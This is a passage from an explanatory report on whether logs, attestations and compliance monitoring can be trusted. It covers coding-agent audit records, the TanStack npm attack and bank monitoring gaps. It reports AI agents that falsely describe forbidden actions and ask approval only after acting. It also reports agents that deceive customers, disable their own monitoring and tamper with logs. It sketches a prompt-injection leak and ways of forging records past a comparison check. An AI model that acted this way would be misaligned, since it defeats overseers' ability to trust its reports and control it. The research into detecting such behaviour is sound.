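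## Whether the record itself can be trusted

The verdicts on the March emails were only as reliable as the logs behind them. An unaltered log can still be missing entries, and even a complete one can contain false entries. For example, if a harness records an approval that nobody gave, the entry is false even though nobody altered it.

Logs can become incomplete by accident. In November 2025, OpenAI set an environment variable incorrectly when it split a service into smaller ones, according to its status page (OpenAI, 2026). The software then dropped audit-log events for part of the API Platform, the company's service for developers. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. It discovered the gap in February 2026, after a customer reported it.

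### What hash chains, signatures and timestamps prove

The usual protection for a log is tamper-evident logging, which makes later changes detectable. It relies on the fact that, in practice, nobody can find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain like the one in the email case, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

H is the hash function, eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ means that the software joins the two before hashing. Suppose a log has entries for a request, a payment and a report. If someone later edits the payment, its hash no longer matches the stored one. If they replace the stored hash as well, the report's hash stops matching, because the software computed it from the old value. Deleting the payment or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

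But someone with full access can recompute every hash from the payment onwards, and the new chain will verify. They can also cut off the last few entries, since a shorter chain is still valid. To notice either change, a checker has to compare the latest hash, called the head, with a copy that the person who made it couldn't reach.

A digital signature is made from the log's head and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. This makes the log harder for outsiders to rewrite, because they can't sign the new version without the private key. But if the harness holds that key, it can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

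An outside timestamp also limits the key holder's ability to alter the log unnoticed. The software sends the head to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both with its own key. Because the head depends on every earlier entry, the service's reply proves that the whole log existed in that exact form by that time. If the company rewrites an entry a week later, the new head won't match the timestamped one. The service receives only a hash, so it can't check the content. A timestamp also doesn't stop a company from preparing two versions of a log, having both stamped, and later showing the more flattering one.

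None of these methods constrains what the software writes in the first place. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to its record and modified the program to write falsely as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a statement the model had never made, that all the tests passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. This is unsurprising given Zhao and colleagues' proof that integrity can't show completeness, but it shows that a "tamper-evident" record can still be inaccurate.

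### What agent frameworks record

Dai and colleagues also audited sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks keep a log to which they only add entries, and the other thirteen keep no such log. In all three cases, the framework is the log's only writer. One of the three also computes a checksum over its log, but the checksum has the same weakness as aider's hash chain.

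Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, did the audit by reading the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the last. Human annotators rechecked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The sample includes only coding tools with public source code, so it excludes products such as Claude Code. The audit describes what the frameworks provide by default, since a company that deploys one can add outside logging, as the firm in the email case did with its mail gateway.

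SWE-agent, a widely used framework that accepts only one tool call per reply, can leave tool calls out of its records. When a model sends several calls at once, or includes an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, the framework rejects the reply and asks for another. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the unmodified framework with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls. The saved records lack 37 of them, spread over 19 runs, and nothing in those records indicates that any are missing.

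SWE-agent refused nearly all the missing calls, so the records may still be accurate about what was done to the files, but they are unreliable about what the agent tried to do. If the agent tried to delete a folder before doing something harmless, an auditor might find no trace of the attempt. Other frameworks did much better. Of 365 unaltered records from five frameworks, the researchers judged that 33 would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

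### How well models and people detect altered records

Dai and colleagues tested whether an auditor with only the harness's record could spot a false one by reading it carefully. They ran five coding agents, all using Claude Sonnet 5, twice on each of fourteen tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in open-source software. Three models and a panel of people then read the records, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final code changes, neither of which the harness had written.

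The records helped the models work out what had gone wrong. With them, Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. With only the final code, none did so in more than 17%.

The models were much worse at judging their evidence. Each had to quote the passages it relied on and label which were corroborated, that is, based on something other than the agent's own words. A mechanical rule then traced each quotation to its writer. Sonnet 5 labeled 87% of its quotations as corroborated, but only 69% were under the rule. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. The rule was lenient because it accepted tool output as corroboration even when the harness itself had filed it.

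For the detection test, the researchers made altered copies of 115 records. In each copy, they removed one item, changed one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or added one that never occurred. Readers saw one copy at a time. On the human panel, three people judged each copy and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
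| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of false records, but it also flagged many clean ones. If ten records in a thousand were false, Gemini would, at these rates, catch eight or nine of them and also flag more than 400 clean records. Sonnet 5 would catch about five and flag about 50 clean records. In either case most alarms would be false, and the auditor would need some other way to sort them.

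These rates apply to careful forgeries. The researchers revised their alterations until Sonnet 5, shown the original and altered copies side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Cruder changes would presumably be easier to catch. The human readers were volunteers the researchers knew, not professional auditors. An experienced auditor might do better, but would still have only one account of the run.

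Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers gave two of the models the falsified aider records, along with honest ones, and asked directly whether each was a faithful account. Sonnet 5 objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (8 of 14). Invented text was easier to detect, and Sonnet 5 caught the false statement about passing tests in all 14 records that contained it. But when the researchers asked it only what had happened in the run, as someone who wants a log summarised would, it quoted that statement as the agent's own words every time.

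### A second writer and a comparison in both directions

The mail gateway in the email case kept a second record of one kind of action. Dai and colleagues built a more general system for coding agents. Every harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so their system records events at both points. A proxy between the harness and the model logs each request and reply. On the computer, other software logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Both write to a ledger that the harness does not control and that has its own hash chain and external timestamps.

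A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. It splits both into small units, such as one piece of model text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool. The harness left something out if a unit is only in the ledger, and invented or rewrote something if a unit is only in the record. The program has to check for both, because searching the record for everything in the ledger would expose SWE-agent's missing calls but not aider's invented statement, which added a sentence without removing anything.

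The comparison needs a short set of rules for each record format and exemptions for text that a harness has a legitimate reason to write itself. The researchers tested it on several sets of runs.

| Records tested | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider, modified to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 of 115 with later ones |
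| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The detection rates are far above those of any reader with a comparable number of false alarms. In the DeepSeek runs, the program flagged 37 of the clean records, almost a third, when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run goes into the record but the harness never sends it back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy. After the researchers exempted this and a few other cases, only one false alarm remained. But they wrote the added exemptions to remove known errors, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how often the program would flag new clean records.

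For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before any record existed. The program raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported missing calls in 15 of them, all from SWE-agent, and those calls really were missing. To test whether the rules were too loose to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

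Zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5%, and the records come from only fourteen tasks. The result for the two harnesses the researchers added later also depends on a correction to their scoring script. The original script couldn't read one of the formats properly and found three of eight removed messages, while the corrected version found all eight.

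To test the program against a forger who had studied its rules, Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the run succeeded, because the program checked whether a sentence appeared in the ledger but not how many times. A forger could therefore copy an early "tests pass" to a point after the tests had started to fail. A stricter version, which generally lets each ledger entry match only once, stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness, where the original version had flagged none.

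### False results that reach the model too

The comparison can miss a false record if the harness gives its own model the same false information. Suppose a test fails, and the harness changes the result to "passed" before it sends the output to the model and writes the record. The proxy then logs the false result too, so the two accounts agree.

Dai and colleagues built such a harness and ran it on fourteen tasks. Eleven of them produced a failing result, which the harness falsified. The proxy's log did not help detect this, but the software on the computer had separately recorded the test process's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. The exit code exposed the false result in all eleven runs and raised no alarm in fourteen runs without falsification. For an agent that makes payments, the bank's transaction record could play a similar role, since it would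 show whether the money had moved, regardless of what the harness sent to the model.

An exit code carries very little information. It stays the same if a program finishes normally and the harness then changes a figure in the output. Yet it is the only outside evidence for the last output of a run, which never goes back to the model. The comparison also ignores the prompts that the harness writes, so a forger could put false text there.

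Giving a model the ledger to read does not replace the mechanical comparison. On the original runs, adding the ledger changed how often each model named the fault by at most two percentage points. In the experiment with false test results, the ledger misled a reader because it contained the false line.

The company that runs the ledger can rewrite it, which is the problem the client had in the email case. The database blocks changes, but the company can switch that protection off. In this design, the hash of each entry also omits the time of the event, so the company could change a time without breaking the chain. That would matter a great deal in a dispute about whether approval came before or after an email.

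The model provider may hold its own copy of the model calls, which can be checked against the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and each was identical to the ledger's version. For the two harnesses they added later, OpenAI returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. A company can't make this check if its provider doesn't store its calls, and the provider never sees which files changed.

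All these results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes under one operator. The detection rates may not hold for an agent that works for days, uses a web browser or acts mainly through other companies' services.

### Costs and privacy

The second writer takes few resources to run. The proxy added about a millisecond to a model call. The ledger has to hold roughly 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, but the researchers' version held 2.78 times as much as those records because some harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the software kept each version. Maintenance may be a bigger burden than storage, since someone has to update the comparison rules whenever a framework changes its record format.

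Privacy is a harder problem because a full ledger contains every prompt and tool output, which for a loan assistant would include applicants' financial details. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list includes message histories, memory accesses and tool use, which investigators need to reconstruct an attack. The experts also warned that such reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system. The paper leaves the balance between forensic detail, data protection law and trade secrets as an open research question.

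A log that nobody can alter also conflicts with a person's request to have their data deleted. The design by Dai and colleagues offers a partial solution, although they don't present it as one. Their chain uses a hash of each entry's text instead of the text itself, so an operator could delete the text, keep the hash, and still have a chain that verifies. An auditor could no longer read the entry, but could confirm that a surviving copy was genuine. The hash would only weakly protect something short, such as a phone number, because anyone who had it could hash every possible number until one matched.

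### How often agents misreport their own actions

Even a perfect log will contain any false statements the agent makes. A harness normally records the agent's closing message along with other events, and a reader in a hurry may look only at that message.

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, measured how often agents misdescribe an action that they were not allowed to take. They used simulated office and engineering tasks in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, decides whether an action is permitted. The simulation kept its own log, and a judge model compared each agent's final report with it. Among reports that followed a violation by an agent that had already seen the decisive fact, these shares were false:

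| Model | False reports after a violation |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 71% |

The rates vary so widely that an average would mean little. They also cover only episodes with a violation, and violations were uncommon. Muse committed one in about 3% of episodes, so it both broke a rule and misreported it in roughly 2%. All four are fairly small models with public weights, and gpt-oss dates from 2025, so we can't assume the figures hold for the strongest commercial systems. The judge's labels also contain errors. When it called a report false, its label matched the reference label about 90% of the time.

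Approval records can mislead because some agents took the forbidden action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When the approver refused, the agent reported that it had been unable to complete the task. In a separate set of 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false after such a late request, compared with 8% otherwise. Part of that difference comes from Muse, which often asked late and made false reports about 70% of the time whether or not it had asked late. The association also held in Gemma and gpt-oss, where late requests were rare. An auditor who saw only the approval log would conclude that the agent had asked before acting and accepted the refusal. A record kept outside the agent, showing when the action happened, would reveal that the request came afterward.

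Fayyazi and colleagues also examined published customer-service conversations by four commercial models from the first half of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. For 26% of 227 changes that broke the service's policy, the agent first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It did this for none of 667 permitted changes. Those models are now old, and the result shows only that the behaviour isn't confined to small open models.

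Companies have disclosed cases involving current commercial agents, but no comparable rates. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes six cases reported by OpenAI in which its models hid mistakes or made up data. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes an agent that weakened a safety monitor and then denied it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation tried to tamper with logs so that the scorer would accept their cheating. Nobody can calculate a rate from such reports, because companies choose which incidents to disclose and seldom say how many runs they examined.

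Many false reports contain real data in the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied a benchmark in which AI agents did research and wrote papers about it. Only 21 of 135 papers passed the benchmark's integrity check, although a different judge passed twice as many in a sample of 30. The researchers traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, run or metric.

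Compliance software that only checks whether a reported number appears somewhere in the agent's files would have accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. If a loan assistant's report gives an error rate of 2%, finding "2%" in the logs proves very little, because the figure may come from last month's model or from a test on different applicants. The software has to establish which run produced the number.

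## Provenance: valid attestations on malicious software

Software engineers already have a standard way to record which run produced a software package. A build attestation is a signed statement of the package's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made. It identifies the source code repository, the workflow (a scripted series of steps) that turned the code into a package, and the platform that ran the workflow. Developers can read this information before installing a package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. npm's *Generating provenance statements* describes one attestation that links a package to its source code and build instructions, and another that the registry generates when an authorised user publishes the package.

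Valid provenance does not show that a package is safe. A package can come from the right repository, through the right workflow, and still steal the passwords of everyone who installs it.

### How SLSA grades build provenance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework that grades build provenance by how hard it is to forge. The SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

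| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the code |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

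Anyone can forge provenance at Level 1. At Level 2 a forger has to mount a deliberate attack, though it may be easy, and at Level 3 the attack is beyond the ability of most adversaries. The framework recommends Level 3 for most software releases, but existing build platforms usually need significant changes to reach it.

These levels cover only the route from source code to package. A separate Source Track, which version 1.2 of the framework reintroduced, covers how changes enter the source code, including whether anyone reviewed them.

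### Eighty-four malicious releases in six minutes

TanStack is an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for web applications. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages, 84 in total. At least one of those packages had more than 12 million downloads a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

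Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud Compromises the TanStack Ecosystem* says the project "did everything right on paper": every maintainer used two-factor login, every release had signed provenance, and the project used trusted publishing, so it didn't have to store a long-lived npm credential. With trusted publishing, the registry trusts one named workflow, which can obtain a short-lived credential when it runs.

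TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) traces the attack to three weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone. An automated workflow ran code from an outsider's proposed change, and that code left altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged someone else's harmless fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, and the attacker's code took the short-lived credential from the build machine and uploaded the packages to npm. The attacker did not steal any npm credentials from TanStack and, according to the security advisory OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), did not modify the release workflow.

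Each malicious package searched the machine that installed it for cloud, GitHub and other credentials, then tried to infect other packages the victim maintained. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one downstream victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says the damage was limited to the company's GitHub environment and reports no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

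The attestations on the malicious packages named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's hosted build machines. SLSA's maintainers write that these details were accurate and that the attestations looked exactly like those on legitimate packages. This differs from the aider experiment, where the record protected by a valid hash chain was false.

The tests failed in both runs of TanStack's release workflow, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. The attacker's code, which was running inside the same workflow, uploaded the packages instead. A developer who reads that the workflow produced a package will probably still assume that its publishing step packaged the project's own code. Linsley suggests verifying the source of each publication more closely, to detect uploads from unexpected steps.

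### The disputed level

The security company StepSecurity reported that the packages had valid SLSA Level 3 attestations, as did several other reports. SLSA's maintainers reject this claim. They put npm's built-in provenance at Level 2 and list three ways the build platform fell short of Level 3: one build could plant files in another's cache, a build could access the signing identity, and the attacker's code could persist from one build to the next. They argue that a platform that met Level 3 would have prevented this attack.

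The specification supports them, since it explicitly forbids cache poisoning. The conclusion also suits the maintainers, because it means their highest level didn't fail. It is more worrying for anyone who relies on attestations that security specialists got the level wrong. A valid signature doesn't show whether a platform isolates its builds, so somebody has to examine the platform.

Level 3 only gives assurance that the platform faithfully turned the source code into a package, which can be true even if the source code is malicious. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

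### Which checks would have caught it

Provenance does stop a simpler attack, in which someone registers an impostor package and hopes developers install it by mistake. The attacker can't produce provenance from the real project's repository, so a developer who requires that provenance will reject the package. The TanStack attackers got past this defence by working inside the real project's workflow.

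| Check | Likely result in the TanStack case |
|---|---|
| Is the signature valid? | Pass |
| Are the repository, workflow and builder the expected ones? | Pass |
| Did the source code go through review? | Probably a pass, since the attacker's code never entered the main branch |
| Did the release run succeed? | Fail, in both runs |
| Does an independent build from the same source give the same package? | Fail, if the build is reproducible |

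Checking whether the run succeeded would have been the easiest useful test. In the first run, the registry received packages at 19:20:39 and the run ended in failure eight seconds later. An alert for failed runs that had published packages would have come too late to prevent publication, but it could have warned users almost immediately. Standard SLSA tools don't check the outcome of a run, and TanStack had no alert of its own. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50.

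SLSA's maintainers estimate that such an alert could have cut the exposure by hours. Linsley's timeline suggests a smaller gain, perhaps half an hour, because the researcher was so quick. Much of the later delay came from an npm rule that stops a project from withdrawing a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's security team to remove the files.

The alert would also have depended on luck. The runs failed only because the attacker's code happened to break the tests, and Linsley expects that a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

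An independent rebuild can reveal the tampering even if the attacker makes no mistakes. Another party builds the package from the same source on its own machines, where the altered cache has no effect, and compares the result with the published version. The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields the same output, and somebody has to pay for the second build.

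GitHub, which owns npm, changed several defaults between March and July 2026. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that workflows started by untrusted outsiders can now read the shared cache but not write to it, which closes the route used against TanStack. npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so an attacker who controls the workflow can't publish alone. But staged publishing is optional, and projects have adopted it unevenly.

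Attacks with valid provenance have continued. In August, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) described ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance. Mascellino (2026) reported a further case from September in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

### SolarWinds and the author's signature

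Some developers who commented on GitHub's changes wanted package authors to sign releases with their own keys. That would have stopped the TanStack uploads if the key had been somewhere the build machine couldn't reach. An author's signature doesn't help if the author signs whatever the build machine produces. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted a backdoor into the company's Orion network-management software during the build. SolarWinds then signed the finished update, correctly identifying itself as the source, and sent it to customers, including US government agencies.

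### Bills of materials that disagree

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. The credit-scoring tool described earlier produces one as part of its evidence. A company can search its SBOMs for a component with a known flaw or for one of the malicious TanStack versions. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require SBOMs for software products on the EU market.

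In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested whether different tools produce the same list for the same software. They took 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub and generated a fresh lockfile for each, which records the exact version of every package an installation selects. They then ran three widely used SBOM generators and measured what share of the lockfile's packages each one listed, averaged over the projects.

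| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |

Syft and Trivy both leave out many development dependencies, which are packages that programmers use to build or test software but don't deliver with it. The low figures therefore don't mean that the tools missed more than half of what the JavaScript projects shipped. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development ones, so it would have scored 100% against production packages alone. But in two projects that used other package managers, it listed both kinds in full. A bug in Trivy's exclusion lets some development packages through.

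Prado and colleagues blame the standards for much of the disagreement, because the main SBOM formats specify how to describe a component but not which components to include. An SBOM may therefore leave out development packages. The TanStack malware ran during installation, so it could infect a programmer's computer through a package that never reached a customer. A company that searched such an SBOM might have concluded that it was unaffected.

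In other cases, the tools simply left out information. When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs, which would pass an automated check that tests only whether an SBOM exists. None of the three tools ever filled in the supplier's name, although the US government's 2021 list of minimum elements includes it.

### The federal attestation form

The US government's response to SolarWinds relied on statements from software producers. President Biden's executive order of May 2021 led to a 2022 memorandum, M-22-18, and then to a standard form from the cybersecurity agency CISA. Agencies had to obtain the form before using certain software. The producer attested in the form that it followed secure development practices from a NIST framework. The form is a declaration in ISO/IEC's sense, but a false statement to the government can bring legal liability.

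On 23 January 2026, the White House budget office made the form optional. Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (memorandum M-26-05). Vought also faulted the earlier policy for ignoring insecure hardware and diverting agencies from requirements suited to their own needs. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own assurance policies. They may continue to use the form and may write contracts that require an SBOM on request.

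In CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*, Nick Leiserson, a cybersecurity official under Biden, called the decision to rescind the 2022 memorandum a step backward. Leiserson said the memorandum was meant to use the government's buying power to improve the whole software market, and that the new one puts nothing in its place. Leiserson also disputed that the form was a burden, citing a government estimate of three hours and 20 minutes of paperwork, and predicted that separate forms for each agency would take more work.

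Steve Lipner of SAFECode, a software industry group, similarly argued that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and had only to state that it followed the practices, without documenting how. He mainly complained that the form covered only part of the NIST framework. He saw consistency as its great advantage, because one attestation served the whole government and agencies didn't need scarce experts to write their own requirements.

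Neither side measures the form's effect on security. Vought's memorandum calls the process unproven but cites no data showing that it failed or that companies cut security spending to comply. Leiserson's figure measures paperwork, and Lipner relies on professional judgement. None of the three cites a comparison of vulnerabilities or breaches at software producers before and after they had to attest.

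If, as Lipner argues, good companies could sign the form easily because they already followed the practices, the form changed little at those companies. Any security benefit must have come from weaker companies that improved in order to sign, or that lost government business because they couldn't. Because the form asks for no evidence, it is hard to tell which companies improved and which merely signed. The new policy is no better tested. *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the policy's practical effect "remains to be seen".

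### When an agent signs truthfully

The signed statements that Kainan and Hershman propose for coding agents work much like build attestations, and they would stop some impersonation. The TanStack attacker's commit listed "claude" as its author and used a fabricated GitHub address, though the commit had no connection to Anthropic's Claude. Anyone can type a name into a commit, but signing a statement as a particular company's harness requires that harness's key.

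The signature on an agent's log therefore helps establish the log's origin, but not that the agent was doing what its owner wanted. Suppose an applicant sends the bank's loan assistant a document with hidden instructions to email other applicants' files to an outside address, and the assistant obeys. The log records the correct model, tool, recipient and time, and the harness signs it with the correct key. The mail gateway's log matches. A second writer can expose a false record, but this record is true. To catch the leak, the bank needs a rule about who may receive which files, such as the grants in policy P-7, and a check that applies it.

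Accurate evidence can also accompany a harmful action when no attacker is involved. An agent that misunderstands a request to "clear out the old files" and deletes current ones can leave a complete and accurate log of the deletion.

If the agent can run commands on the machine that holds the signing key, even the log's origin is in doubt. The agent is in the same position as the build steps at TanStack, which had access to a credential they should not have been able to reach. Hidden instructions in a document could lead the agent to find the key and sign entries for things that never happened. It would make sense to apply SLSA's Level 3 rule for build platforms here too, and keep the key on a separate system that no tool call can reach.

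## Scope: financial monitoring that ran but missed the transactions

A rule about who may receive which files protects loan applicants only where a check applies it. A check's scope is what it covers, which is separate from whether a record is complete. Suppose the bank runs two loan assistants and connects only one to its compliance software. The connected assistant's log may be complete, and every check on that log may be correct. But the other assistant could email applicants' files to anyone, and the compliance report would still show no violations.

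Banks had this problem long before anyone ran AI agents. They use software to search payments, market orders and customer names for signs of crime. In three cases from 2024, regulators found that such software had run for years while checking only part of what it should have.

### TD Bank

American banks have to look for money laundering and report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Large banks use software that checks transactions against rules called scenarios, such as one for large cash deposits. A match produces an alert, which an analyst reviews, and the bank files a report if the activity looks suspicious.

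TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a transaction monitoring system that left out most transactions. From about 2011, it didn't cover domestic ACH payments (electronic transfers such as wages and bill payments), most cheques, or transfers between accounts at the bank. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the system didn't monitor 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which were 92% of all transactions by number and 74% by value. These details come from the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in October 2024.

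The programme looked adequate on paper, with a qualified compliance officer, written policies, and software that produced more alerts than the bank's staff could handle. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) puts the backlog in 2018 at more than 70,000 alerts. Anyone who judged the system by the number of alerts might have concluded that it was monitoring too much.

The bank also wrote periodic assessments of what the system covered. In its 2017 assessment, it correctly noted that nobody was monitoring domestic ACH payments. Later assessments listed ACH as covered, although the system monitored only international ACH payments, a small part of the total. FinCEN says this error persisted because the bank never mapped or tested which types of transaction the system covered. Internal auditors reviewing the bank's risk assessment checked whether controls existed, but not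 whether staff were using them properly. The bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admits nor denies these findings.

Even where the bank extended its monitoring, the added coverage could be nearly useless. In 2020 it added Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These produced an alert only when a customer moved about $9,000 or $10,000 within five days. Zelle limited customers to $10,000 in any 30 days, so a customer would have had to use almost the whole allowance in five days to come near either threshold. The bank's compliance executives were literally correct when they told their supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), in July 2021 that the bank did "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

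Some employees knew about the ACH gap and proposed monitoring these payments in 2012, but an executive turned them down. Another employee tried in 2019 and 2020, also without success. The size of the gap became clear in 2023, when the bank was replacing its software and a consultant warned that the new system would produce many more alerts. One internal presentation put the difference at $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. Executives saw at least four such comparisons between August 2023 and February 2024. According to FinCEN, the bank started to reduce the risk only after a regulator learned of the gap.

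Much of the delay is due to cost, because somebody has to read every alert that a wider scope produces. When staff wanted to update an old list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alarms, so staff could remove countries but not add any.

The Department of Justice concluded that TD Bank had wilfully failed to maintain an adequate programme, and that three money-laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* page lists $1.8 billion in criminal penalties. The OCC's *Consent Order* also barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets of September 2024.

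The 92% figure doesn't measure how much crime the bank missed. The unmonitored payments varied in risk, and the largest of the three networks dealt mainly in cash, which was nominally in scope. The bank had switched off several scenarios for large business cash deposits in 2011, intending to recalibrate them, and left them off until late 2022. Monitoring ACH payments would not have caught that network's cash deposits.

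### JPMorgan

Banks that trade on exchanges also have to watch for market abuse such as spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders they plan to cancel. In September 2020, JPMorgan settled spoofing charges with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets. As part of the settlement, the bank told the CFTC that its systems monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges.

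At that time, the bank's monitoring was missing more than 99% of the order messages on one US exchange. According to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024), this gap lasted from 2014 to 2021 and covered billions of messages. Most came from three algorithmic trading firms that accessed the exchange through the bank. There were gaps of varying size at 30 or more venues worldwide.

JPMorgan says it didn't know about the gaps in 2020, and the CFTC did not charge it with making a false statement. But a count of exchanges doesn't measure the share of orders that the software examines on each. A bank could connect its software to all 40 exchanges, receive 1% of the orders from one of them, and still report the same count.

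Staff found the problem in June 2021 while they were adding a new exchange. Someone had failed to configure certain data feeds, so the orders never reached the surveillance software. The bank's quarterly reconciliation, which checked whether the data in some of its surveillance systems was complete, could have revealed this, but it left out feeds that came directly from exchanges. The bank considered an exchange a "golden source" that needed no testing. However, a copy of an exchange's order data can still fail to reach the bank, even though the exchange's own record may well be the best available.

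The CFTC concluded that JPMorgan had failed to supervise its business diligently and imposed a penalty of $200 million, half of which the bank could offset against payments to other regulators. The bank admitted the facts about the gaps and their causes. The OCC (2024) imposed a penalty of $250 million, and its *Consent Order* required the bank to keep a complete list of its trading venues, reconcile order data automatically, and search the missed data for misconduct. The bank could not add a venue without the OCC's agreement.

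JPMorgan said that it had found the problem itself and that its review of the missed data had found no employee misconduct or harm to clients, according to InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance*. The bank was reporting on its own data, but the claim is plausible because unexamined orders can be legal. The OCC lifted its order in March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps*.

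### Starling Bank

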